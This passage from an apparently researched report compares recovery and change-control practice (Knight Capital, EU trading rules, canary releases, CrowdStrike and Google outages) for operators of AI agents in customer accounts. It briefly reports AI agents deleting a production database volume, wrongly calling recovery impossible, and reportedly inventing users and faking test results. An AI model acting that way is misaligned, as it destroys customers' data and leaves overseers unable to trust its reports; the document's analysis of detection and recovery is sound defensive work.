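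Other customers could not assume that Railway would recover their data. On 7 May, less than two weeks later, the user muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply was that backups are optional and that the 48-hour grace period covers a deleted volume but not one the customer has wiped. It did not offer a disaster backup. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now tells customers that only copies they have exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume. It recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was.

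Lemkin could have rehearsed a rollback in a few clicks before putting real records into his app. He would have learned that he could start one himself and that it covered the database. He might also have discovered that the preview and the live app shared a database, because rolling back one would have changed the other. Once the app was in use, the same test would have discarded any records added after the checkpoint.

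Rehearsal results also go out of date. Replit's rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and users must restore the live database separately. This protects customers' data better because undoing a bad code change no longer erases recent records. But someone who repeated Lemkin's steps today would recover the code without the data.

Both agents were too pessimistic about recovery. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it described deleting a volume as the most "irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion two days later. With a little persistence, people discovered that the agents were wrong. A false report of success would be more dangerous, because nobody would keep looking for the missing records. Such a report is easy to imagine, since Lemkin said that Replit's agent had also invented 4,000 users and faked test results.

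Anyone checking a restore therefore needs evidence that the agent could not have written. Railway's guide suggests comparing the number of rows in each table and then looking at some recent entries, but an agent could make the totals match by inventing records. It would be harder for the agent to fake a match with an outside source, such as the Stripe payments that Crane used.

### How long a clean copy lasts

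Crane and Lemkin both noticed the data loss while a recent copy still existed. If an agent changes the wrong e-mail address in a few accounts, the error might go unnoticed for weeks. During that time, the host keeps making backups that contain the error and discarding older ones that don't. The table compares the retention periods that Railway and Neon have published with the 44 days of the Instagram case.

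| Copy | How long it lasts | Available after 44 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, deleted volume | 48 hours | No |
| Railway, daily snapshots | 6 days | No |
| Neon, history of a Replit database (2025) | Typically up to 7 days | No |
| Railway, weekly snapshots | 27 days | No |
| Railway, continuous archive | Roughly 4 weeks | No |
| Railway, monthly snapshots | 89 days | Yes |

Railway takes a snapshot every 30 days and keeps each one for 89 days. The last clean snapshot may be almost 30 days older than the first wrong change, so an operator relying on these snapshots can be sure of a clean copy only if it notices the error within 59 days. That copy might not include accounts opened shortly before the error.

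Restoring the whole database from such an old snapshot would repeat the problem PocketOS had with its three-month-old backup. It is usually better to open the old copy beside the live database and restore only the entries that are wrong. Railway's continuous archive works this way, creating a second database while the original stays in use. The operator still has to know which entries the agent changed. A backup doesn't contain that information, so the operator needs to keep a log of the agent's actions for at least as long as the backups.

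## Automated trading after Knight Capital

Trading firms were letting software commit large sums of money at high speed well before companies gave AI agents access to customer accounts. Regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules for how these firms must limit, monitor and stop their programs, and one of the European rules sets a time limit in seconds. One of the best-documented failures happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A faulty software release cost Knight more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes.

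### One server out of eight

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault lay in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading programme for retail investors, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once activated the old function.

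Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. After that, any server running Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. Installing in stages probably gave no warning either, because orders for the new programme would not arrive until the programme opened on 1 August.

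That morning, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

### What Knight noticed, and when

At 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, other orders for the new programme triggered the first of 97 automated e-mails to Knight staff. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the failure.

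When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account also received trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

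If detection means someone in charge could see something was wrong, Knight's detection time was short and almost all of the 45 minutes was containment time. In the Instagram case, by contrast, Meta took 44 days to discover the takeovers and, by its own account, about a day to stop them. Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while SMARS went on trading. They did not need to know the cause to disconnect SMARS, but the firm had given them no guidance on when to do so. Elsewhere in the company, Knight automatically shut down some trading strategies when their losses passed a limit.

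### A rollback that spread the fault

While searching for the cause, staff rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders for the new programme kept arriving with the flag set, and without the new code those servers began to run Power Peg too. If SMARS spread these orders evenly across the eight servers, the share reaching Power Peg would have risen from one in eight to 100%. The SEC does not say when the rollback took place, so how much of the loss it caused is unknown.

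The old version had been harmless in July because no order carried the flag. By 1 August some orders did, and Knight had never run the old code on them. Rolling back a program doesn't change the data, settings and other systems around it, so the older version may receive inputs it was not written for.

The same could happen to an account agent. Suppose the code "R" in a company's refund queue means "refund now" until an update changes it to "review first". If the operator rolls the agent back without converting the queue, the old version will pay every refund waiting for review.

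A rehearsal would have caught the rollback error only if Knight had reinstalled the older version on a test server and sent it current orders, including the flag. Checking that the old version started up would not have revealed the problem. If Knight had disconnected SMARS from the market before changing the code, the mistaken rollback would have caused a delay but no financial loss.

### Undoing the trades

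Even a perfect version rollback would have left Knight holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Canceling the trades would have been the simplest state reversal, but each trade had a counterparty who had bought or sold in good faith.

US exchanges limit which trades can be cancelled. Under their "clearly erroneous" rules, a firm generally has to ask within 30 minutes of the trade, and the price has to be far enough from a reference price. A trade made by mistake at an ordinary price therefore stands. The threshold is higher for events that affect many stocks at once, and in 2012 it was 30%. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. According to the SEC, 37 stocks had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so Knight's trades stood in most of the stocks whose prices were visibly distorted.

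Knight had to rely on compensating actions, selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. It lost $460 million on those positions. Closing them did not undo the trades that investors had made at distorted prices during the 45 minutes, which left some worse off and others better off.

The 30-minute deadline gives other traders certainty about their trades, but it means a firm can request a reversal only if it detects its error in time. A firm that noticed its error after a day would have lost that right, however obvious the error was.

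### The American rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers whose systems connect directly to an exchange, and it works in four steps:

1. The broker must set limits in advance on credit and capital, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and must have controls that prevent orders from exceeding them (subsection (c)(1)(i)).
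2. Its controls must also stop erroneous orders, meaning those with an abnormal price or size and those that appear to be duplicates, whether singly or over a short period (subsection (c)(1)(ii)).
3. It must keep a written description of the controls and review how well they work at least once a year (subsections (b) and (e)(1)).
4. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply (subsection (e)(2)).

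The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, but sets no time limit. After the event, the SEC decided what that meant for Knight, finding that the firm should have had limits that blocked orders automatically, a check on what SMARS was sending out, and clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule still applied in July 2025, when the SEC sought comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

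The annual review and certificate did little to protect Knight. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than stating that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the chief executive had not noticed it. An operator could likewise certify its agent's rollback procedure without anyone having tried it.

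Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, it rehearsed its disaster recovery over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to the checklist for future tests, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Five seconds in the European rules

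The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific. The main requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept the rules after leaving the EU, and its version appears under the heading *General organisational requirements*.

| Stage | What the firm must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Have a person designated by senior management authorise the program or any substantial update | 5 |
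| Before release | Test it in an environment separate from live trading | 7 |
| Before release | Set limits on the number of instruments and trading venues, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders | 8 |
| During trading | Block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and disable a program after a set number of repeated executions | 15 |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds | 16 |
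| During trading | Compare its own records with those of exchanges and brokers | 17 |
| In an emergency | Cancel unexecuted orders at once | 12 |
| In an emergency | Shut the program down without disrupting the market, and manage the orders and positions left over | 14 |
| Every year | Assess its own compliance and issue a validation report | 9 |
| Every year | Test systems and controls at twice the highest volume of the past six months | 10 |
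| Every year | Test its arrangements for continuity and shutdown | 14 |

The time limit reads, "Real-time alerts shall be generated within five seconds after the relevant event." The UK version has the same sentence, and *General monitoring obligations*, from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets a similar limit for exchanges and other trading venues. The rules were still in use in February 2026, when the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) based new, non-binding guidance on them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

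The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), in the text as adopted, then requires the firm to act "as soon as possible", subject to a qualification about reasonable efficiency and expense. The response could therefore take much longer than the alert. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that SMARS ran. If it had received an alert after five seconds and then taken five minutes to disconnect, it would have lost roughly $52 million at that rate, and less than 2% of that loss would have occurred before the alert.

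A control that stops trading automatically would have saved more. Article 15 requires one for repeated executions, and the program stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders a program sends and compare the total with the customer's original order, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed that order. ESMA doesn't mention Knight, but this check addresses the kind of error that occurred with Power Peg.

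Article 12 of the regulation requires firms to have a stop control, which it calls kill functionality. In an emergency, a firm must be able to "cancel immediately" any orders it has sent that have not yet led to a trade, but the control does not reverse completed trades. Firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year, but the regulation does not require them to measure how long a stop takes and sets no time limit beyond the word "immediately".

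It is hard to tell how much these rules have reduced erroneous trading. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the FCA reviewed a sample of trading firms and also found significant variation in how well they complied. Supervisors therefore still need to check what firms do, even with detailed rules in place.

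### Why a wrong refund is harder to see than a wrong order

Trading limits work because a computer can compare every order with numbers available at that moment, such as the market price, the size of the order and the firm's total position. Knight's error was enormous by most of these measures, but an account agent's error may be unremarkable by all of them, so similar limits might not catch it.

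After the bad update, the refund agent from the first section makes as many changes per hour as before, and for ordinary amounts, so a cap on number or value would never trip. The Instagram takeovers were probably too few each day to noticeably raise the total number of password resets on a service of that size.

Trading firms can also check their trading records against the exchange's. Article 17 requires them to do this in real time if the exchange supplies its records in real time. Account operators can do something similar for refunds by comparing the agent's log with the payment processor's records. This would reveal a refund that the agent recorded but never sent, or sent twice, but not one that the customer wasn't entitled to. For a changed e-mail address, there may be no outside record to check, and only the customer would know that the new address is wrong.

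Another difference is that the customer, not the agent's operator, bears the loss. Knight was trading with its own capital, so the error appeared in its positions at once and gave it every reason to act. When an agent sends a customer's password reset link to a thief, the operator's accounts look the same as before.

Market manipulation can be hard to recognise because it can consist of orders that each look normal. Article 13 of the European rules in *General organisational requirements* therefore gives firms more time to detect it. A firm's surveillance system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the work is partly manual. The system must be able to replay past orders, and staff must check suspicious patterns against the firm's other trading. The firm must also review the system every year for false alarms and missed cases.

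This seems a better model for most account errors than the five-second alert. An operator could search each day's changes for suspicious combinations, such as a new e-mail address followed by a new username. By having someone contact a sample of the customers, the operator would learn of many errors within a day or two. A five-second limit would still suit actions that break a fixed rule, such as sending a reset link to an address that is not on the account. If a requirement for agents copied the phrase "relevant event" without listing such rules, an operator could comply by sending alerts about server faults and never detect a wrong refund.

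### What operators of account agents could adopt

Hard limits can work for AI agents if the operator bases them on the purpose of the action as well as its size. For refunds, the direct equivalent of ESMA's check on split orders is a rule that the total refunded on a purchase must not exceed what the customer paid. The limit has to apply to the total because an agent that cannot issue a $500 refund might issue five of $100. ESMA warns of the same evasion by traders, and it expects that neither a trader nor a trading desk can override a hard limit alone. It also recommends softer limits that trigger an earlier warning and that a trader may override.

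Human approval does not replace these limits. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program has chosen the price, quantity or timing, even when a person authorises each order. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's refunds a day is in much the same position as the person authorising those orders, since the agent has already chosen the customer and the amount.

The stop control also applies to account agents, where the equivalent of cancelling unexecuted orders is cancelling pending refunds and account changes. It is therefore more useful if the operator delays risky actions before they take effect. Article 12 also requires the firm to know which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Without the same information about an agent's actions, an operator might have to stop every agent to halt one. ESMA adds that a firm must be able to suspend trading software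 from a supplier without the supplier's consent. A company that buys its agent from a vendor would want the same right, because it could otherwise have to wait for the vendor to act, as PocketOS had to wait for its cloud host to restore its data.

The European rules also require both the trader in charge of a program and someone from a risk function to monitor it. The risk monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Compliance staff must at all times be able to reach whoever can use the stop control. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions and technology staff worked on the fault, but neither group had instructions on when to disconnect. An operator of an AI agent would need to name the person who may stop it and make clear that they can do so before anyone has found the cause of a fault.

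Periodic testing is worth adopting, although an annual test may be too infrequent for agents that change every few weeks. ESMA expects firms to test their order limits before first use, after major changes to the software that applies them, and after any event suggesting that the limits may not work. It says firms should consider retesting a trading program after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. An operator would also have to record how long the stop and the recovery took, which the trading rules do not require. Knight's experience in October 2011 suggests that the drill should also end with a check that no test data remains in the live system.

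The rules for cancelling trades are the least useful part of the comparison. They rely on a public market price to show that a trade was wrong, and a changed address or a disclosed message has no such price. They also depend on the firm noticing an error within minutes, while an account owner may need weeks.

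## Release and recovery practice in cloud services and banks

Cloud companies and banks change their software constantly, and some changes are faulty. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook for reliability engineers, reports that new code and new settings triggered most of Google's incidents. Both industries therefore rely on change management, the procedures for approving, releasing, monitoring and, if necessary, reversing changes to live software. The operator of an AI agent makes comparable changes whenever it edits the prompt, switches models, adds a tool or revises the refund policy that the agent reads.

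### How an ordinary change reaches customers

If a bank wants its refund agent to accept a new kind of receipt, someone first classifies the change by risk. A routine change with a good record may go ahead under a standing approval, a riskier one needs a named approver, and an emergency fix may go out before its full review. The author of the change then writes down what will change and why, and writes a back-out plan covering how to return to the earlier version and who decides to do so.

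A team tests a change away from live accounts, and someone other than the author approves it. The team then releases it to a small share of customers. If the results look normal, the team extends it to everyone, and if they don't, the team or an automatic system reverses it. Reviewers afterwards examine what went wrong and whether an earlier step should have caught it.

Companies that handle payment cards must follow a version of this procedure. Requirement 6.5.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), version 4.0.1, applies to changes to any system component in live use. The company must document the reason for the change and its effect on security, get approval from an authorised person, and test that the change does not harm security. It must also have procedures to address failures and return to a "secure state". Requirement 6.5.6 adds that the company must remove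 test data and test accounts before a system enters live use. Leftovers of this kind cost Knight Capital nearly $7.5 million in 2011.

The standard is meant to protect card data, so its requirement to return to a "secure state" offers account holders only limited help. An operator could meet it by restoring the agent's previous version and confirming that no card numbers had leaked, while hundreds of customers still had the wrong refund. The requirement also sets no deadline for reaching that state, and a company could probably satisfy it with a written procedure that nobody had ever carried out.

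### A canary release in numbers

During a canary release, engineers compare the part of the service that runs the new version (the canary) with the rest (the control). In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. A 1% error rate across the whole service may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately.

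The operator also has to run the old and new versions at the same time. If it replaced the old version and compared this week with last week, a weekend or a holiday sale could hide a fault or look like one.

If the canary does much worse than the control, the release system can halt and reverse the change automatically or call an engineer. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared internal service that Google uses for this comparison. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). The remaining three-quarters need other safeguards.

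The refund agent from the first section makes 250 account changes an hour. If an updated version handles 5% of them as a canary, it processes 500 cases in 40 hours. If the old version gets 0.2% of cases wrong and a faulty update gets 1% wrong, the operator should expect 1 error in those 500 cases from a sound update and 5 from a faulty one.

The actual number will vary by chance. For rare, independent errors, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* errors when the expected number is λ:

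P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If the operator sets an alarm at 4 errors, it won't go off for a faulty update that produces 0, 1, 2 or 3. With λ = 5, the probabilities of those counts are 0.7%, 3.4%, 8.4% and 14.0%, which add up to 26.5%, so the alarm detects the fault about 73% of the time. With λ = 1, a sound update sets off the alarm 1.9% of the time.

Whether detecting 73% of such updates is good enough depends on what the operator does after the canary. Releasing the same update to everyone for 40 hours would have produced about 100 wrong refunds instead of 5, so the canary greatly reduces the harm even when it raises no alarm. But more than a quarter of such updates would pass, and releasing one of them to everyone would then produce 60 wrong refunds a day.

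Google recommends releasing updates in several stages of increasing size. If the update passed the first stage and went to a quarter of traffic, the second 40 hours would cover 2,500 cases. In those cases, a sound update would cause 5 errors on average and a faulty one 25. An alarm at 12 errors would catch nearly every faulty update and stop about 1 sound update in 200.

### Errors that stay hidden during the canary

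These figures all assume the operator sees each error as it happens. This is realistic for a web server, which returns an error code when it fails. But a refund to the wrong customer produces no error code, so the operator may learn of it only when someone complains.

If only one affected customer in ten complains before the 40 hours are over, the operator can expect 0.5 complaints from the faulty update and 0.1 from the sound one. An alarm set at 4 complaints would almost never catch the faulty update. Lowering the threshold to a single complaint helps, but still misses most faulty updates and stops nearly one sound update in ten.

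| First canary stage | Expected errors seen, sound / faulty | Alarm at | Sound update stopped | Faulty update caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, every error seen | 1 / 5 | 4 | 1.9% | 73% |
| 1,000 cases, every error seen | 2 / 10 | 6 | 1.7% | 93% |
| 500 cases, a tenth of errors seen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 4 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 500 cases, a tenth of errors seen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 1 | 9.5% | 39% |
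| 500 cases, staff find 80% of errors | 0.8 / 4 | 4 | 0.9% | 57% |

The operator could restore the original odds by running the canary on ten times as many cases, but this would also produce ten times as many wrong refunds. A better option, shown in the last row of the table, is for staff to check all 500 cases against the purchase records. If each check takes three minutes, the review takes 25 hours of work, and it can find errors that customers would never have reported.

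The other option is to run the canary for longer. Google warns that a canary has to last at least as long as one unit of work, which may be hours for video encoding. The work of changing an account is arguably unfinished until the customer has had a chance to notice a mistake. That could take months for a recovery e-mail address, and few operators would hold back an update that long.

Canary releases are also harder to evaluate in customer accounts because the canary and the control usually share a database. If the new version writes a wrong address into a customer's record, the old version may later send a reset link to it, making the control look faulty too. Google's calculation of how little a canary puts at risk counts only failed requests. Google notes in a footnote that this excludes incidents such as data leaks, where even a few affected customers may be too many.

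Testing with artificial traffic does not always avoid the problem either. In the chapter's example of a billing system, artificial orders might reach the credit card companies and charge real customers.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company released new detection settings for Windows machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The settings made the machines crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes after their release.

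By then the update had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate that TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* repeats. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. Many kept restarting before they could download the corrected file, so staff at hospitals, airlines and other companies had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but roughly full recovery took almost 11 days, about 200 times as long. The company tracked recovery by comparing the number of Falcon installations online with the number before the update. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% were back online by the evening of 24 July, California time, and about 99% by the evening of 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% means roughly full recovery.

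Detection and containment together took those 78 minutes, which would be a good result for most operators. The version rollback worked, but it could help only machines that had not yet crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to new settings that used a 21st value when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing value, it read memory it should not have and crashed. Earlier settings of the same type had caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never looked for it. SecurityWeek lists the lack of a specific test among the causes.

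A canary would have caught this fault easily, because a crash is visible at once and the file crashed nearly every online machine that received it. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, but it treated detection settings as routine data and sent them to everyone. After the outage, it promised to release those in stages too, starting with a canary. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by testing each new model carefully while letting staff edit the refund policy for all customers at once.

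### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Google made a similar mistake the following year, but its engineers responded much faster. Ventrata, a company that takes bookings and payments, reposted Google's full incident report for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services has permission and is within its quota. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part did not run in any region during the release because only a new kind of policy entry could trigger it. Such an entry arrived on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, with blank fields where the code expected values. Google's database copied the entry around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

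| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Reliability engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing an off switch for the faulty part |
| 25 minutes | The switch was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch was in place, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google published its first notice to customers |
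| About 2 hours | Every region except one in the central United States had recovered |
| About 3 hours | Google's preliminary end of the incident |

The last two times come from the preliminary report on Google's status page (Google, 2025). The full report gives about 2 hours 40 minutes for the slowest region. Kyrala (2025) reports in *Incident Review* that GitLab, which uses Google's cloud, measured 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption to its services. The longer figure therefore matches at least one customer's experience. Some Google products took longer to clear their backlogs.

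Google had built an off switch, which it calls a "red button", into the feature from the start, but preparing the switch and rolling it out took half an hour after the engineers had found the cause. An operator that promises it can stop an agent at once should therefore measure the time from the decision to stop it until the command reaches the last server.

The slow region had a separate problem. When Service Control restarted there, so many copies contacted the same database at once that they overloaded it. Engineers had to delay some restarts and send part of the load elsewhere. A rehearsal in a small region would probably have missed this, because recovery worked well in the smaller regions that day. A bank might have the same trouble if it tested correcting 20 accounts and later had to correct 20,000 while customers were using the same system.

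Google's status page was late because it depended on the services that had failed. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud and lost it in the same outage. Ventrata posted its first warning about 42 minutes after the outage began, before Google's first notice, and soon added that some payments might not be going through. For the same reason, an alarm for a faulty agent should not depend on that agent.

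Afterwards, Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to distribute global data gradually. It also promised to keep new features of this kind off by default so that it could turn them on for internal projects first. Google said this would have exposed the fault before it affected customers.

In both outages, as at Knight Capital, released code contained a fault that did no harm until new data triggered it. A staged release of the code had therefore not exposed the fault. For an account agent, the equivalent data might be a new type of customer, a new product or a rewritten policy, so the operator would need to put these through a canary release too.

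### Drills on live systems

Both companies learned from a real failure how their recovery worked. Some large technology companies also cause small failures on purpose to learn this under controlled conditions. *Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on reliability engineering, describes one such drill that went wrong.

Google engineers ran a drill to find services with unknown dependencies on a test database. They blocked access to that database, one of about a hundred, and within minutes people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the drill and tried to reverse the change, but the reversal failed. They then used another method, which they had already tested, and restored access within an hour. Nobody had tried the reversal in a test environment before the drill, and Google afterwards required such tests for drills of this size.

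The drill revealed hidden dependencies, as planned. It also showed that the back-out plan did not work, which is arguably a more serious problem, but engineers were watching and had a second method ready.

Facebook, now Meta, had long run what it called "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all its data centres, and its apps were unavailable for about six hours. In *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the Facebook engineering executive Santosh Janardhan wrote that the company had never rehearsed losing the network between its data centres. The drills still helped, because they had taught staff how to bring services back without a sudden surge in traffic and power use, which this recovery also required, and the restart went fairly smoothly.

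These exercises tested whether a service would recover, and neither exercise required anyone to find and correct wrong entries in customers' accounts. An operator could run the planted-error rehearsal from the first section on its live system, using small refunds to its own staff's accounts. This would avoid charging real customers while still testing the payment processor, the complaints desk and the people who approve corrections.

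### What the EU requires of banks

European Union law requires banks to rehearse recovering their computer systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. The European Commission added technical standards in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774. Both cover the computer systems that a bank's AI agent would be part of, though neither was written specifically for AI agents.

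| Subject | What the bank must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect anomalous activity promptly, set thresholds that trigger a response, alert the responsible staff automatically, and test these mechanisms regularly | Act, Article 10 |
| Changes | Record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change | Act, Article 9 |
| Fall-back | Identify who does what to abort a change or recover from one that failed | Standards, Article 17 |
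| Independence | Separate those who approve a change from those who request or implement it | Standards, Article 17 |
| Recovery tests | Test continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems behind critical or important functions | Act, Article 11 |
| Restored data | Check and reconcile data after a recovery, including data rebuilt from outside sources | Act, Article 12 |

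The rule on restored data comes closest to what account holders need. It requires a bank to check that its records agree with each other before it treats recovery as complete. PocketOS had to do similar work by hand. Article 12 also requires a bank that restores backups with its own systems to use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source, which rules out keeping the only copy on the same volume.

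Article 25 of the standards requires banks to test recovery in severe but plausible scenarios and to switch from their main systems to their backups. Banks must show that they can run their critical functions on the backups for long enough and then return to normal. The tests must also challenge the assumptions behind the recovery plan, such as the assumption that the storage volume will still be there.

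The law sets few numerical limits in this area. Each bank sets its own recovery time and recovery point for each function, and the law does not define "promptly" as a specific length of time. The technical standards are stricter for central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, and require them to be able to recover their critical functions within two hours. A regulator can therefore set a numerical recovery limit when it considers a service important enough.

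Banks must also notify their supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301. Neither period starts until the bank detects the incident, so a bank that took 44 days to notice a faulty agent could still report on time, although its supervisor might then ask whether its detection had met Article 10.

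### Failure rates across the software industry

The best-known figures on failed changes come from DevOps Research and Assessment, a research group at Google that shares the abbreviation DORA with the EU law. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers. It uses three measures that bear on recovery:

- The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix.
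- The failed deployment recovery time is how long it takes to recover from such a release.
- The rework rate is the share of releases that nobody planned and that an incident made necessary.

RedMonk (2025) explains that the researchers added the rework rate in 2024 as a second sign of instability because the change fail rate behaved differently from the group's other measures.

In the group's 2024 survey, the best teams reported that about 5% of their changes failed and that they recovered in less than an hour, while the weakest reported that about 40% failed and that recovery took between a week and a month. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, has published more recent data. Its *State of AI impact in engineering* puts the industry benchmark for failed changes at 4%, with many organisations now moving up or down by 3 percentage points.

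AI coding tools may be part of the reason. DORA found that teams using more AI released more changes but had less stable releases. These survey estimates cover AI that helps write software, so they don't provide a failure rate for agents that act in accounts. They suggest that operators will release changes faster and have less time to observe each one. Speed need not be harmful, though, since nearly 40% of respondents belonged to teams that did well on both speed and stability.

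An operator could score well on all three measures and still leave errors in customers' accounts. If it withdraws a bad update in ten minutes, its recovery time is ten minutes, however long it takes to correct the refunds. And a release counts as failed only once someone intervenes. If the fault behind the Instagram takeovers came from a software release, that release would have counted as a success for 44 days.

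### Why averages mislead

Davidovič objects to average recovery times because most incidents are short and a few are very long. He studied records of 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents at three companies, according to slides by Nash (2022). He then drew two groups of simulated incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the averages.

The averages often failed to show the improvement, and they sometimes showed one when nothing had changed. According to jabenninghoff's summary in *Measuring Incident Duration*, the median and the 95th percentile (the duration that 95% of incidents stay within) did not work well either.

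That analysis uses a model based on one of the three companies. Half of the modeled incidents last less than 70 minutes, but 5% last more than nine hours. The long ones raise the mean to about 153 minutes, more than twice the median. By chance alone, the average of 100 incidents would typically differ from the true mean by about 19%, and the average of 10 would differ by about 60%. A real improvement of 10% would be too small to distinguish from this random variation.

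Two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, de Vesine and Luck, say that average recovery times produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives". A team could, for example, lower its average by declaring more trivial incidents. Verica, which collects public incident reports, found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity. According to InfoQ, 53% of the incidents in Verica's collection ended within two hours, but companies choose which incidents to publish.

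jabenninghoff accepts that the mean is misleading but argues against giving up on durations. In the same model, with a better-suited average and 100 incidents in each group, a cut of 50% showed up in about 97% of trials. A cut of 10% showed up in only 8%, and detecting it reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group. At 100 incidents a year, that would mean 40 years of records before the improvement and 40 after it. Durations can therefore reveal large changes, or differences across many companies, even though they rarely reveal a small improvement at one.

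The operator of an account agent will probably have only a handful of serious faults a year, and it may not know about all of them. With so few cases, it could not use an average to show that its detection had improved by a tenth, or even a quarter. A limit that applies to each case avoids this problem and can be set in several ways.

Percentiles work when there is plenty of data. An operator that corrects thousands of small errors a year can sensibly promise to fix 95% of them within a day. With only ten incidents a year, the 95th percentile is the longest correction time or close to it, so it will vary a lot from year to year.

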